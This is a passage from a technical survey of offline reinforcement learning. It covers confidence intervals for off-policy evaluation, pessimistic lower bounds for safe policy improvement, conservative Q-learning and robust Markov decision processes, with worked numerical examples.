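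Optimisation can also introduce error. An incomplete search over the outer class only loosens the bound, but an incomplete search over the inner class gives a minimum that is too high, so the "lower bound" may exceed the return. Jiang and Huang trained both networks by alternating gradient steps, which do not guarantee a global minimum. To stabilise training, they also let the weights depend on each record's reward and next state, which loosens the interval. On a small taxi simulation with 2,000 states, the interval was visibly wider than in a version without this change.

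### A guarantee for finite data

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits Jiang and Huang with intervals that are valid for finite samples. Their main theorems do not cover that case, but an appendix does, by adding an allowance for sampling error. They call this allowance loose for practical purposes. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, value functions up to 100, density ratios up to 10, a million records and 95% confidence, their formula makes one of the allowance's two terms about 1,600, although no policy can return more than 100.

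Jiang and Huang, in their appendix, control the sampling error of L for all pairs of w and q at once. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, control it only for the true value function q_π, which is enough and gives a much smaller allowance.

They also assume very little about the data. The reward and next state in each record must come from the true process, given the state and action, but any mixture of unknown and changing policies may have chosen the actions, and the records may depend on one another. The sample size is the number of transitions, so 100 runs of 50 steps give 5,000 observations, compared with 100 for methods that reweight whole trajectories.

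The construction starts from the errors e_i = r_i + γq(s′_i, π) − q(s_i, a_i) of a candidate q on the n records. (In practice they replace q(s′_i, π) by q at one or more actions drawn from π.) Even the true q_π has non-zero errors, because the next state is random, so the average squared error would not identify it. Feng and colleagues instead multiply the errors of different records and give more weight to records that resemble each other. The weight comes from a kernel k, for instance a bell-shaped function of the distance between two state-action pairs x_i and x_j. The kernel Bellman loss ℓ(q) is defined by

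ℓ(q)² = (1/n²)·Σ_i Σ_j e_i·k(x_i, x_j)·e_j.

If q is too high throughout some region, the errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products are mostly positive and add up. The errors of q_π have no such pattern, so their products mostly cancel.

To measure how well they cancel, Feng and colleagues use the fact that each error of q_π averages zero given everything that came before it. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and a known inequality limits how far its average can stray from zero, even if the terms are not independent. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

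ℓ(q_π) ≤ ε_n, where ε_n = √(2c·log(2/δ)/n).

The constant c is at most 4·k_max·r_max²/(1 − γ)², where k_max is the largest value of the kernel and r_max is the largest absolute reward, so the owner can compute ε_n before seeing any data. With 10,000 times as many records, the new limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit in an earlier version of the method shrank with the fourth root of n, so the same increase in records reduced it by a factor of 10.

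The primal lower bound is the smallest value of q(α, π) among all q in Q with ℓ(q) ≤ ε_n. If Q contains the true value function q_π, then q_π meets this constraint with probability 1 − δ, and when it does, the minimum cannot exceed ρ(π). DRADP uses the same reasoning with a set of occupancies. The difficulty is again that the minimisation must be solved fully, and here it has as many unknowns as records.

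The dual lower bound avoids this. Let L_n be the expression L with averages over the n records, and let ‖w‖ be the size of w in the space of functions that the kernel generates, which is large if w takes large values or changes abruptly. For every w in that space,

min over q in Q of L_n(w, q) − ε_n·‖w‖/(1 − γ) ≤ ρ(π)

with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, insert q_π. L_n(w, q_π) differs from q_π(α, π) = ρ(π) only by the weighted average of the errors, divided by 1 − γ. By the definition of the kernel loss, that weighted average is at most ‖w‖·ℓ(q_π), and hence at most ‖w‖·ε_n. The minimum over q cannot exceed the value at q_π, and subtracting the allowance gives the result.

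Apart from the allowance, this is Jiang and Huang's ρ̃_Q. The inequality for q_π holds for all w simultaneously, so the analyst can use the same data to search for a good w and stop at any time. A poor w lowers the bound but does not invalidate it. If Q is a ball in a kernel space, meaning all functions up to a certain size, the minimum over q has an exact formula, so the inner search cannot end too early. If Q is convex and at least one of its members has a loss strictly below ε_n, the best dual bound equals the primal one.

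The analyst may choose Q after looking at the data, for example as a ball around a good estimate of q_π, as long as Q contains q_π. But the analyst must fix the kernel for w beforehand or choose it using separate data.

### Why the value class must be restricted

The bound depends on Q containing q_π. Letting Q contain every function would guarantee this, but Feng and colleagues prove that the lower bound is then minus infinity unless the states in the data include practically every possible starting state. The proof adds a number z to q_π in every state that does not occur in any record. This changes none of the errors e_i, so the new function fits the data as well as q_π does. But the implied return changes by z times the probability of starting in an unrecorded state, and z can be any number.

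If the rewards are known to lie between 0 and R, values must lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so the bound is finite. This restricts Q only weakly, because an unrecorded starting state can still have any value in that range. Useful bounds need assumptions, such as smoothness, that allow the values of unrecorded states to be estimated or bounded from recorded ones.

Data can contradict such an assumption but cannot confirm it. Feng and colleagues propose rejecting Q if every function in it has a kernel Bellman loss of at least ε_n. This test rejects a Q that contains q_π with probability at most δ. Passing it does not show that Q contains q_π, because functions that agree with q_π on every record and differ elsewhere have the same loss as q_π. Jiang and Huang also warn that their assumptions cannot be verified and that practitioners should not use the intervals as they are. They leave open whether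 an interval could always be valid, with only its length depending on the errors in both classes.

An owner with a known transition model is better off in this respect, because DRADP's inequalities can then be checked state by state.

### The experiments of Feng and colleagues

They tested the dual bound on an inverted pendulum, CartPole and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, with γ = 0.95 and horizons of 50 to 100 steps. For each, they trained a good policy, then made a nearly deterministic version to evaluate and a more random version to collect the data. They compared the bound with their own earlier method, two methods based on reweighted trajectories, and a bootstrap applied to fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates q_π by repeated regression. They averaged the results over 50 trials with δ = 0.1, which means an interval should miss the true return at most 10% of the time.

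The new intervals contained the true return in every comparison and were much shorter than those of the earlier method. The trajectory-based method with a finite-sample guarantee gave much wider intervals. The bootstrap, whose guarantee holds only for very large samples, gave shorter intervals, but they missed the true return in far more than 10% of trials, and in every trial of one comparison.

The new intervals, by contrast, were too conservative. With 5,000 transitions on the pendulum, the observed failure rate stayed close to zero even when the permitted rate was large. Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to their cautious choice of Q, which included all functions up to ten times the size of their estimate of q_π. This rule worked in the tests, but it does not ensure that Q contains q_π, so the experiments support the method as used in practice rather than the theorem.

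In an experiment on an artificial problem with a known q_π, the size limit was set to 1, 10 and 100 times the correct value. The choice strongly affected the interval's length for small samples, but much less from about 2,000 transitions on. The length shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and it was smaller when the data-collecting policy resembled the evaluated one. A cautiously large value class therefore adds little to the interval's length when there are plenty of data from a similar policy.

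### Intervals for large samples

CoinDICE, the method of Dai and colleagues, starts from the flow equations summed with features. It considers every reweighting of the n records within a distance of ξ/n from equal weights, where ξ comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and is 3.84 for 95% confidence. For each reweighting, it computes the highest return among the admissible occupancies. The smallest and largest of these returns are the ends of the confidence interval.

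Dai and colleagues' main theorem is that the interval's coverage approaches the stated confidence as n grows, if the records are independent and the underlying optimisation problem has a unique solution. They also give finite-sample guarantees. Computing the interval takes two optimisations, while a bootstrap needs one for every resampled dataset. In their benchmarks, the intervals were shorter than those of existing methods, and their coverage was closer to the stated confidence.

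The treatment of feature error is a problem for safe policy improvement. Both ends of the interval estimate the highest admissible return, which lies at or above the true one. Dai and colleagues set this error aside by assuming that the features are rich enough. If they are not, more data make the interval more likely to exclude the true return. For (b, c) with the constant and the indicator of s1 as features, the highest admissible return is 90, so as the data grow, the interval narrows around 90 and excludes the true return of 82. An owner with a baseline of 85 would then accept a worse policy with high confidence. If the lower end used the lowest admissible return, as in DRADP, feature error could only lower the bound, but the interval would be longer.

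*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves these large-sample intervals by addressing a weakness of the ordinary bootstrap. Transitions from the same trajectory depend on each other, and earlier experiments showed that resampling single transitions can misrepresent the error of an estimate. Resampling whole trajectories avoids this but requires complete ones. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the transition probabilities from all available fragments, generate new trajectories from the estimated model, and repeat the evaluation on those. They prove that the intervals' coverage approaches the intended level as the amount of data grows, for problems with a finite horizon and few enough states to list. In most of their simulations, the intervals were shorter than those of the alternatives.

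Their analysis also shows that evaluation is hard because the variance of the standard estimate contains the squared density ratio at each step. State-action pairs that the policy visits often but the data rarely contain therefore contribute most of the uncertainty.

*PERRY* (2025) gives two ways to build confidence intervals from a mix of real and synthetic data. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) addresses problems with a single decision, and its intervals are meant to contain an individual outcome rather than the average return.

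### Confidence for one policy and for a chosen policy

All these probabilities apply to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data. Jiang and Huang state this explicitly for their allowance, and Feng and colleagues' inequality concerns the value function of a single policy. According to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all work on such intervals makes this assumption. Intervals for an estimated optimal policy are harder to construct, particularly if several policies are optimal.

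An owner who computes bounds for many policies and adopts the one with the highest bound is more likely to rely on a failed bound than an owner who computes only one. If each of 20 bounds fails with probability 5%, and the failures are independent, at least one fails with probability 64%. A failed bound is higher than the policy's true return, so the owner is more likely to choose that policy, just as the optimiser's curse favours policies with lucky estimates.

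The simplest correction divides the accepted risk among the candidates. For N policies, δ becomes δ/N, and the limit of Feng and colleagues becomes

ε_n = √(2c·log(2N/δ)/n).

Because N appears inside a logarithm, the correction is small when there are few states. Covering the million or so deterministic policies of a problem with twenty states and two actions multiplies ε_n by 2.2 at δ = 0.05. With 1,000 states the factor is almost 14, and offsetting it takes nearly 190 times as many records, while with 10²⁰ states the bound is useless.

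Restricting the candidate policies reduces this factor. For example, the candidates could be limited to policies that are greedy for a weighted sum of 10 features of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and two actions, the greedy choice in each state depends on which side of a plane the weight vector lies on. A thousand planes cut a ten-dimensional space into at most e⁵⁶ regions, so apart from ties there are at most that many policies, and the factor drops from 14 to 4. The value class Q must also contain the value function of every candidate, including the bad ones, which is a much stronger assumption than containing the value function of one policy.

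Sample splitting makes the correction unnecessary, because the second half of the data evaluates a single fixed policy. However, splitting makes the allowance about 1.4 times as large and leaves less data for choosing the policy. If the policy fails the acceptance test and the owner tries another on the second half, the correction becomes necessary.

Feng and colleagues list simultaneous bounds for many policies as future work. Wang and colleagues mention two later advances that each address part of this problem. Dann and colleagues (2023) evaluate several policies at once, but they use data collected by running those policies. Luo and colleagues (2026) use data from other policies, but their guarantee holds simultaneously for many starting states rather than many policies.

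## Learning a policy offline from occupancies and pessimistic values

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of records, without collecting new data. To do this with the minimax interval, Jiang and Huang compute its lower bound for each policy π in a candidate set Π. This bound, ρ̃_Q(π), is the maximum over w in W of the minimum over q in Q of L(w, q). They then choose the candidate π̂ with the highest bound.

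Suppose that Q contains the value function of every candidate. Then no bound exceeds the return it refers to, and for every candidate π

ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ̃_Q(π̂) ≥ ρ̃_Q(π).

If W also contains the density ratio of a candidate policy π, the bound for π is exact, so the chosen policy π̂ is at least as good as π, that is, ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ(π).

### When the baseline supplied the data

The records often come from the baseline policy. If their distribution d_D is the baseline's occupancy, the baseline's density ratio is 1 for every state and action. If the class W also contains the constant 1, then ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ(π_B), which is safe policy improvement if we ignore sampling error. This guarantee doesn't require estimating the baseline's return or density ratio.

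The baseline has to be one of the candidates, and Q has to contain the value function of the selected policy unless that policy is the baseline, whose ratio of 1 makes L equal to ρ(π_B) for every q. A log usually counts all steps equally, but an occupancy gives early steps more weight. In the three-state example, s0 makes up 1% of the records in a log of 100-step runs but has an occupancy of 0.1. Weighting the record of step t by γ^t corrects this mismatch.

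Suppose every bound estimated from finite data is within ε of its exact value. The chosen policy's return can then fall short of the baseline's by at most 2ε, with up to ε from overestimating the chosen policy's bound and up to ε from underestimating the baseline's. This 2ε is the tolerance ζ in the usual requirement.

Suppose the baseline takes action a in s0 with probability 0.1 and b otherwise, and always takes c in s2, for a return of 82.8. Suppose also that W contains all ratios between 0 and 5, and Q all functions with values between 0 and 100. A policy that takes a with probability p, and otherwise behaves like the baseline, returns 82 + 8p. Its density ratio for a in s0 is 10p, so up to p = 0.5 the ratio lies in W and the bound is exact. For (a, c), where p = 1, the ratio is 10. The bound is only 45, because the largest ratio in W covers half of the time spent on action a, and the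 worst q assigns a value of 0 to the other half. The highest bound is 86, at p = 0.5, so the owner gains 3.2 over the baseline. The baseline must be among the candidates, because if they were only the four deterministic policies, (b, c) would have the highest bound, 82, and the owner would lose 0.8.

Jiang and Huang analyze the rule in a small problem where some states have unlimited data on every action and the others have none. If Q is limited only by the range of possible values and W is rich enough, the rule finds the best policy for a modified process in which every state without data gives the minimum reward forever. Choosing the highest upper bound would instead treat those states as giving the maximum reward, a well-known way to encourage exploration. In the three-state example with no data on s1, the bounds are 0 for the policies that choose a, 1 for (b, c) and 10 for (b, d). The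 rule therefore chooses (b, d), a large loss for an owner whose baseline is (b, c). The guarantee for baseline data does not apply here, because data collected by (b, c) would include s1, where that policy spends most of its time. The acceptance test would still reject (b, d).

Searching over π, w and q together is difficult, and Jiang and Huang call it an open problem. They tested a heuristic version, suited to nearly deterministic environments, on CartPole. When an almost deterministic policy had collected the data, the heuristic reliably performed well, while the standard deep Q-learning method, DQN, was less stable.

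### Density ratios without a candidate policy

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, avoid the need for every candidate's value function to lie in Q by solving for the best policy directly. They start from the linear program that maximises d·r over all occupancies satisfying the flow equations, write d as w times d_D, and attach a multiplier v(s) to each flow equation. The result is

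max over w in W of min over v in V of (1 − γ)α·v + E[w(s, a)·(r + γv(s′) − v(s))] − κE[f(w)],

where f is a strongly convex function such as the square, and κ sets the strength of the last term. No policy appears in this expression. It comes from the solution w afterwards, by taking each action with probability proportional to w(s, a)·π_D(a|s), where π_D is the policy that collected the data. Zhan and colleagues first assume that π_D is known and later estimate it by imitating the records.

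V and W need only contain the two functions that solve the program exactly, one in each class. The data need only cover the policy that corresponds to this solution. Earlier analyses needed a condition on all policies or on all functions in a class.

The term with f discourages occupancies far from the data. Zhan and colleagues show why this term matters with a small example. From a starting state A, action L leads to B and action R leads to C. B gives a reward of 1. In C, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but one cannot tell which from the data. The optimal value is 1 in all three states, and V contains only this function. W contains two ratios. One describes the policy that chooses L. The other assigns occupancy to R in A but the remaining occupancy to B, which violates the flow equations. Since the only available v gives B and C the same value, the program without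 f cannot detect the violation and may return the policy that chooses R. That policy picks an action at random in C, so its average return is ½.

The objective is 1 in both cases, so it is useless for an acceptance test. An owner whose baseline returns 0.9 would accept the policy that returns ½. This problem is general to the program without f. If V contains the optimal value function and W contains an optimal density ratio, then apart from sampling error the objective equals 1 − γ times the return of the best policy, even if the program outputs a worse one.

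The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to be near-optimal. Reaching an error of ε relative to the best policy for the regularised problem takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ records. To approach the best policy for the original problem, κ has to shrink along with ε, which raises the requirement to the order of 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many records.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version that needs no assumption about coverage. It caps w at a number B that the user chooses, and its guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy whose density ratio stays below B. They assume that d_D is the occupancy of the policy that collected the data. If that policy is the baseline, its ratio is 1, so the comparison includes it whenever B is greater than 1. Their theorem therefore implies safe policy improvement with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate, although they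 do not present it that way. In the example with the randomised baseline, setting B = 5 gives p = 0.5 and a return of 86, as before.

### Tolerating a small violation of the flow equations

In *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) replace the regularising term with constraints. Their first method maximises the estimated reward over w in W while keeping the total violation of the estimated flow equations below a threshold that shrinks like 1/√n.

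The justification is an inequality that holds for any non-negative vector d, whether or not it is an occupancy. Let π_d be the policy that takes actions in proportion to d. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

|d·r/(1 − γ) − ρ(π_d)| ≤ (total violation of the flow equations by d)/(1 − γ)².

DRADP uses the worst vector that satisfies the combined flow equations, so its estimate of the return is never too high. Ozdaglar and colleagues use the best vector that nearly satisfies them. Their estimate can be too high, but the inequality limits by how much, and subtracting that limit gives a lower bound on the policy's return.

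In the earlier example, a mixture of two distributions gave an estimated return of about 87 for (b, d), whose true return is 10. That mixture violates the flow equations by 0.17 in total. Rewards in the example go up to 10, so the error is at most 171 and the lower bound on the return is −84. This bound is valid and would have stopped the owner from adopting (b, d), but it is far too low to certify anything.

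The method estimates the violation from data using a second function class. For every w in W, this class must contain the function that is +1 in states where w puts too much time and −1 in states where it puts too little. This condition again covers all of W, though it does not concern value functions. Under this condition, the bound on policy loss shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records. The constants remain large. With γ = 0.99, density ratios up to 10, a million records and a logarithmic term of 20, the bound is about 1,300, although no policy can return more than 100.

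Their second method requires only that the classes contain the optimal value function and the optimal density ratio. It adds the constraint that the policy's share of time in each state is at least 1 − γ times that state's share of the data. A true occupancy satisfies this if the process starts from the data distribution. With this constraint, the method does not have to choose actions at random in states where w would otherwise be zero. The bound on the loss again shrinks as 1/√n, but it is divided by the gap, the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one in any state. A single state with two almost equally good actions can therefore make the bound useless, even though confusing those actions would add very little to the loss there.

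### Occupancies of features

For problems with a suitable structure, a few numbers can stand in for the whole occupancy. Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and every transition probability are weighted sums of m known features of the state and action:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ω and P(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s′).

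Every policy's value function is then a weighted sum of the same features, so the condition that Jiang and Huang have to assume for all candidates follows from the structure of the problem. The return depends on the occupancy only through the average feature vector λ_π = Σ d_π(s, a)·φ(s, a), since ρ(π) = λ_π·ω/(1 − γ).

The algorithm estimates the transition weights ψ by regression and then repeats three steps. It finds the value weights θ that make the current λ and policy look worst, shifts the policy towards actions with high value under the θ's found so far, and updates λ by gradient ascent. It returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The number of rounds and the computation per round both grow in proportion to the number of records n, so total computation grows as n².

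To measure coverage, let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and let C_π = λ_πᵀΛ⁻¹λ_π. With probability 1 − δ, the average loss over the random choice of round, compared with any policy π, is at most of order

((C_π + 1)/(1 − γ)²)·m·√(log(T/δ)/n),

where T is the number of rounds. The data only have to cover the average direction λ_π, not every pair that π visits, and any changing mixture of policies may have chosen the recorded actions. Solving for n shows that the number of records grows with the square of C_π + 1. Neu and Okolo's own discussion gives the first power of C_π, which does not follow from the theorem.

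As with density ratios, a similar argument applies here if the baseline generated the data. In that case, λ for the baseline is the average of φ over the records, apart from sampling error. In any direction, the average of the squared component of φ is at least the square of its average, so C for the baseline is at most 1. The shortfall relative to the baseline therefore goes to zero like 1/√n without any assumption about coverage. However, the theorem applies only to the average over rounds, so a particular round may have produced a worse policy.

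If the estimate of ψ were exact, the quantity the algorithm maximises would be a lower bound on the return of each round's policy, because the set of allowed θ includes the true value weights. Neu and Okolo bound the effect of the estimation error in their proof but do not report a lower bound corrected for it.

### Discarding what the data do not cover

A more direct way to get a lower bound is to count only the part of an occupancy that the data support. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, study problems that end after H steps and compute the occupancy step by step from the start. At each step, they clip the occupancy at a fixed multiple of the data distribution and each action's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the data-collecting policy. They then use only what is left after clipping to compute the next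 step's occupancy.

The clipped occupancy never exceeds the true occupancy in any state, and equals it if the data cover the policy. It therefore gives a lower bound on the return if no reward is negative. If some rewards are negative, the discarded part might contain losses, so the owner would first have to add a constant to all rewards so that none is negative. For the randomised baseline with both multiples equal to 5, clipping removes half of the time that (a, c) spends after taking action a. The resulting bound is 45, the same as Jiang and Huang's rule gives.

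Estimating the clipped occupancies to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records. Subtracting an allowance for this error from the estimated return gives a valid lower bound. For the bound to hold for all candidate policies at once, the number of records must grow by a factor logarithmic in the number of candidates. The analysis relies on known features that can express the distribution over next states. It also requires running the estimator separately for every candidate, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that this is computationally feasible for large sets.

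| Method | What the classes or features must contain | Records for a loss of ε | Guarantee for the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The solution of the regularised program | Order 1/ε⁶ | Near-optimality |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, relaxed flow equations | The best density ratio, and the signs of the violations for all of W | Order 1/ε² | Near-optimality, and a loose lower bound through the violation |
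| Ozdaglar and colleagues, with a gap | The best value function and density ratio | Order 1/ε², more if the gap is small | Near-optimality |
| Neu and Okolo | All rewards and transitions | Order 1/ε² | Near-optimality, on average over rounds |
| Huang and colleagues | The distributions over next states | Order 1/ε² | Lower bound for every candidate |

### Conservative Q-learning

Most practical systems train a neural network, the critic, to predict q(s, a) instead of estimating occupancies. They also train a policy to choose actions with high predicted values, which makes them prone to the optimiser's curse for actions that are rare in the records. Conservative Q-learning, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a term to the critic's training objective that lowers the predictions for actions the policy would take and raises them for recorded actions.

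The effect has a simple form if the critic can represent any function and there is no sampling error. As *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, the gap between the true and the learned value is then the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the one that collected the data. With a weight c on the added term, each visit to a state s lowers the value by

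c·Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_B(a|s))²/π_B(a|s).

The gap is zero for the baseline and grows quickly when a policy favours actions that the baseline seldom takes. For the randomised baseline in the example, a policy that takes a with probability p has the learned value 82 + 8p − c·(p − 0.1)²/0.09. With c = 1, the best choice is p = 0.46, which has a learned value of 84.2 and a true return of 85.7. With c = 10, the best choice is p = 0.136, which has a true return of 83.1. A larger c brings the policy closer to the baseline but does not make it worse.

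That is the ideal case. During training, the policy and critic change together, so a critic fitted to one policy may overestimate the value of the next. The paper's Theorem 3.3 therefore guarantees a lower bound only if the critic's underestimation exceeds the error from the latest change in the policy, which requires the policy to change slowly. The bound applies to the average of q over the policy's own actions, so individual predictions, including those for recorded actions, may still be too high.

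The 2021 paper also reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking tasks as the share of random behaviour in the data rose relative to expert behaviour. The paper interprets this as a sign of excessive caution. Some decline would be expected anyway, because the data contained less expert behaviour, but the formula does predict that a method kept close to a poor policy will miss possible improvements.

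### Pessimism about the start instead of every state

A function that lies below the true value in every state can be needlessly low. Suppose the process starts in x or y with equal probability, and the data are consistent with two value functions, one with 80 in x and 100 in y, the other with 100 in x and 80 in y. Both give a return of 90, but a function below both is at most 80 in each state, so it gives a return of at most 80. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) therefore evaluate a policy by the lowest return, from the starting distribution, among all value functions that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the data. They then choose the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

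This resembles the primal bound of Feng and colleagues, with a squared error in place of the kernel loss. Even the true value function has some squared error, so the method subtracts the smallest error that any function in the class achieves against the same target r + γq(s′, π). This correction works if the class is closed under the Bellman operator, meaning that it contains r_π + γP_πq for every q in it. The minimum is then a lower bound on the return with high probability. Adding functions to a class can destroy closure. When value functions are linear in m features and there are few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs fewer records, by a factor of order m, than an earlier method with pointwise bounds.

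Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the method as computationally intractable, but researchers still use it as a theoretical component. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on it for learning from preferences, where people compare recorded behaviours instead of assigning rewards. A lower bound computed this way holds for the reward function inferred from the comparisons, and that inferred function may be wrong.

### Bounding the improvement directly

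An acceptance test needs to know only whether the new policy beats the baseline. With data from the baseline and the density ratio fixed at 1, the baseline's flow equations simplify Jiang and Huang's expression to

L(1, q) = ρ(π_B) + A(π, q), where A(π, q) = E[q(s, π) − q(s, a)]/(1 − γ).

For q = q_π, the term A is exactly the improvement ρ(π) − ρ(π_B). For π = π_B it is 0 whatever q is.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this comparison. For each policy π, the critic finds a value function q that makes π look as bad as possible next to the baseline while still fitting the data, by minimising A(π, q) + β·(mean squared Bellman error of q). The method then chooses the policy with the highest A. The true value function has no Bellman error, so the critic's minimum is at most the true improvement. The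 error term is never negative, so A alone is also at most the true improvement. A is always 0 for the baseline, so it is at least 0 for the chosen policy, which is therefore no worse than the baseline.

The argument holds for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic does not use the rewards and transitions in the data, so the method can only imitate the baseline. With a large β, the method relies on the estimated values. When data are finite, a very large β magnifies sampling error, so Cheng and colleagues claim improvement for a wide range of β but not for every value. They also assume that the policy search succeeds. The method needs a well-chosen β to compete with the best policy that the data cover, but an owner who chooses badly still has some protection. This is valuable offline, where the owner cannot try out several values.

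The comparison is also less strict than the acceptance test, because uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out of A.

### What happens with deep networks

The theorems do not cover neural networks trained by gradient steps, so experiments are needed to check whether a learned value is a lower bound. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared predicted values with actual returns on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. Its predictions were below the actual returns, while those of the alternatives, which included taking the minimum over several critics, were above them, sometimes by an enormous amount. This is encouraging, but a few datasets from one robot cannot establish a guarantee for another problem. Cheng and colleagues report better returns than competing methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, but high returns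 do not show that the predictions are lower bounds, because a policy can also perform well when its predictions are too high or merely well ordered.

Recent work on practical methods has concentrated on returns. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, published in September 2026, study TD3+BC, a simple method that maximises the critic's prediction minus a penalty for departing from recorded actions. They split one large step away from the data into several smaller ones, each with a penalty for departing from the preceding policy. For a fixed critic, they prove that the improvement is at least

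(a sum of squared distances moved, weighted by step size) − (optimisation errors) − 2ε,

where ε is the largest error of the learned objective on the policies visited. Since nobody knows ε from the records, the owner cannot use this inequality as an acceptance test. The objective is also an average of values over recorded states. Even with a perfect critic it is not the return, because the new policy may spend its time in other states.

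Across nine D4RL locomotion tasks, taking the step in one stage or four gave similar scores when the total step was small. For medium steps, the average score was 79.9 with four stages and 41.9 with one. Across medium and large steps together, scores fell below 20 in 25% of the combinations of task and step size with four stages, and in 54% with one. Choi and colleagues do not attribute the gain to repeated re-anchoring alone. A control that anchored the later stages to the first policy instead gave mixed results that were slightly better on average. The first of the four stages also takes a smaller step and supplies the critic's training targets, which may explain part of the gain.

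Splitting the step makes failure less common but gives the owner no way to predict when it will happen. Choi and colleagues identified the favourable range of step sizes after seeing the scores. When they chose a step size on two of the simulated robots and applied it to the remaining one, the results were mixed.

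## Lower bounds from an uncertain model

DRADP needs exact transition probabilities, and the offline methods need function classes that contain certain unknown functions. If there are few enough states to list, estimating the transition probabilities from recorded data and bounding the error in those estimates avoids both requirements. The lowest return a policy has in any model within the error limits is a lower bound on its true return.

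A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set Ξ of possible models, the uncertainty set. Let P̂(s, a, s′) be the estimated probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and e(s, a) the error limit for that state and action. A common choice of Ξ contains every model P with

Σ_s′ |P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)| ≤ e(s, a) for every state and action.

Write ρ(π, P) for the return of π in model P. The bound is

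ρ̃(π) = min over P in Ξ of ρ(π, P).

If Ξ contains the true model P*, a policy's minimum return over Ξ cannot exceed its true return ρ(π, P*), just as DRADP's minimum cannot exceed the return of the true occupancy. The bound then holds for every policy at once, so the owner can compare any number of candidates without correcting for how many there are. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives as an exercise the result that the policy with the highest worst-case return achieves at least that return with a probability no lower than the probability that Ξ contains P*.

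### Two kinds of slack

The set above is rectangular, meaning that it limits the transitions of each state-action pair separately. For a deterministic policy, the worst-case value function then satisfies

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · min over p of p·v,

where p ranges over the distributions within e(s, π(s)) of the estimate. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the solution, as with the ordinary Bellman operator. The inner minimum is easy to find: take a total probability of e/2 away from the most valuable next states and give it to the least valuable one.

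Suppose the estimates for the three-state example are exactly right, but the owner only knows that each is within 0.1 of the truth. In the worst case, every transition then goes to the wrong state with probability 0.05.

| Policy | True return | DRADP bound with the constant and the indicator of s1 | Robust bound with e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 90 | 90 | 85.5 |
| (a, d) | 90 | 10 | 62.1 |
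| (b, c) | 82 | 10 | 74.6 |
| (b, d) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

DRADP's slack comes from features that do not distinguish s0 from s2, and more records do not reduce it. The slack in the last column comes from not knowing the model and vanishes as e goes to zero. Its size depends on how quickly a policy recovers from a stray transition. Under (a, c) the process recovers after one step, while under (a, d) it stays in s2 after a stray transition there.

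A large problem can have both kinds of slack. Suppose a representable function v satisfies v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γp·v for every admissible p in every state. Then v is a subsolution in every model of Ξ, including the true one, so α·v is still a valid bound.

Rectangular sets are popular because other sets are hard to handle. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets. The proof turns a map of n towns and one-way roads into a process without choices, with a reward of 1 in the starting town and 0 elsewhere. Ξ contains every model that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town sum to 1. The lowest return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when some round trip visits every town once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Rectangular sets are pessimistic, however, because they allow every estimate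 to be wrong in the most harmful direction at the same time.

### How large the error limits are

For a problem with S states and A actions, and N(s, a) records of each pair, Petrik and colleagues use

e(s, a) = √( (2/N(s, a)) · log(S·A·2^S/δ) ).

The true model then lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, so the number of records needed for each pair grows with the number of states.

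If the three-state example has two actions in every state and δ = 0.05, 100 records of each state-action pair give an e of 0.37, and the bound for (a, c), 90 − 45e, is 73.3. If the baseline is (b, c) and the owner does not know its return, its best case is 82 + 4.5e. The acceptance test then passes only when e is below about 0.16, which takes around 530 records of each pair. The largest possible distance between two distributions is 2, and with 36 states and 4 actions, 100 records of each pair give an e of 0.81. Reducing e to 0.1 takes about 6,600 records of each pair, or about 950,000 in total.

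The same e lowers the worst-case return more when the horizon is longer. For example, a policy might earn 10 per step forever in a problem that also has a state with no reward and no exit. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, its true return is 1,000, but its worst-case return is 168.

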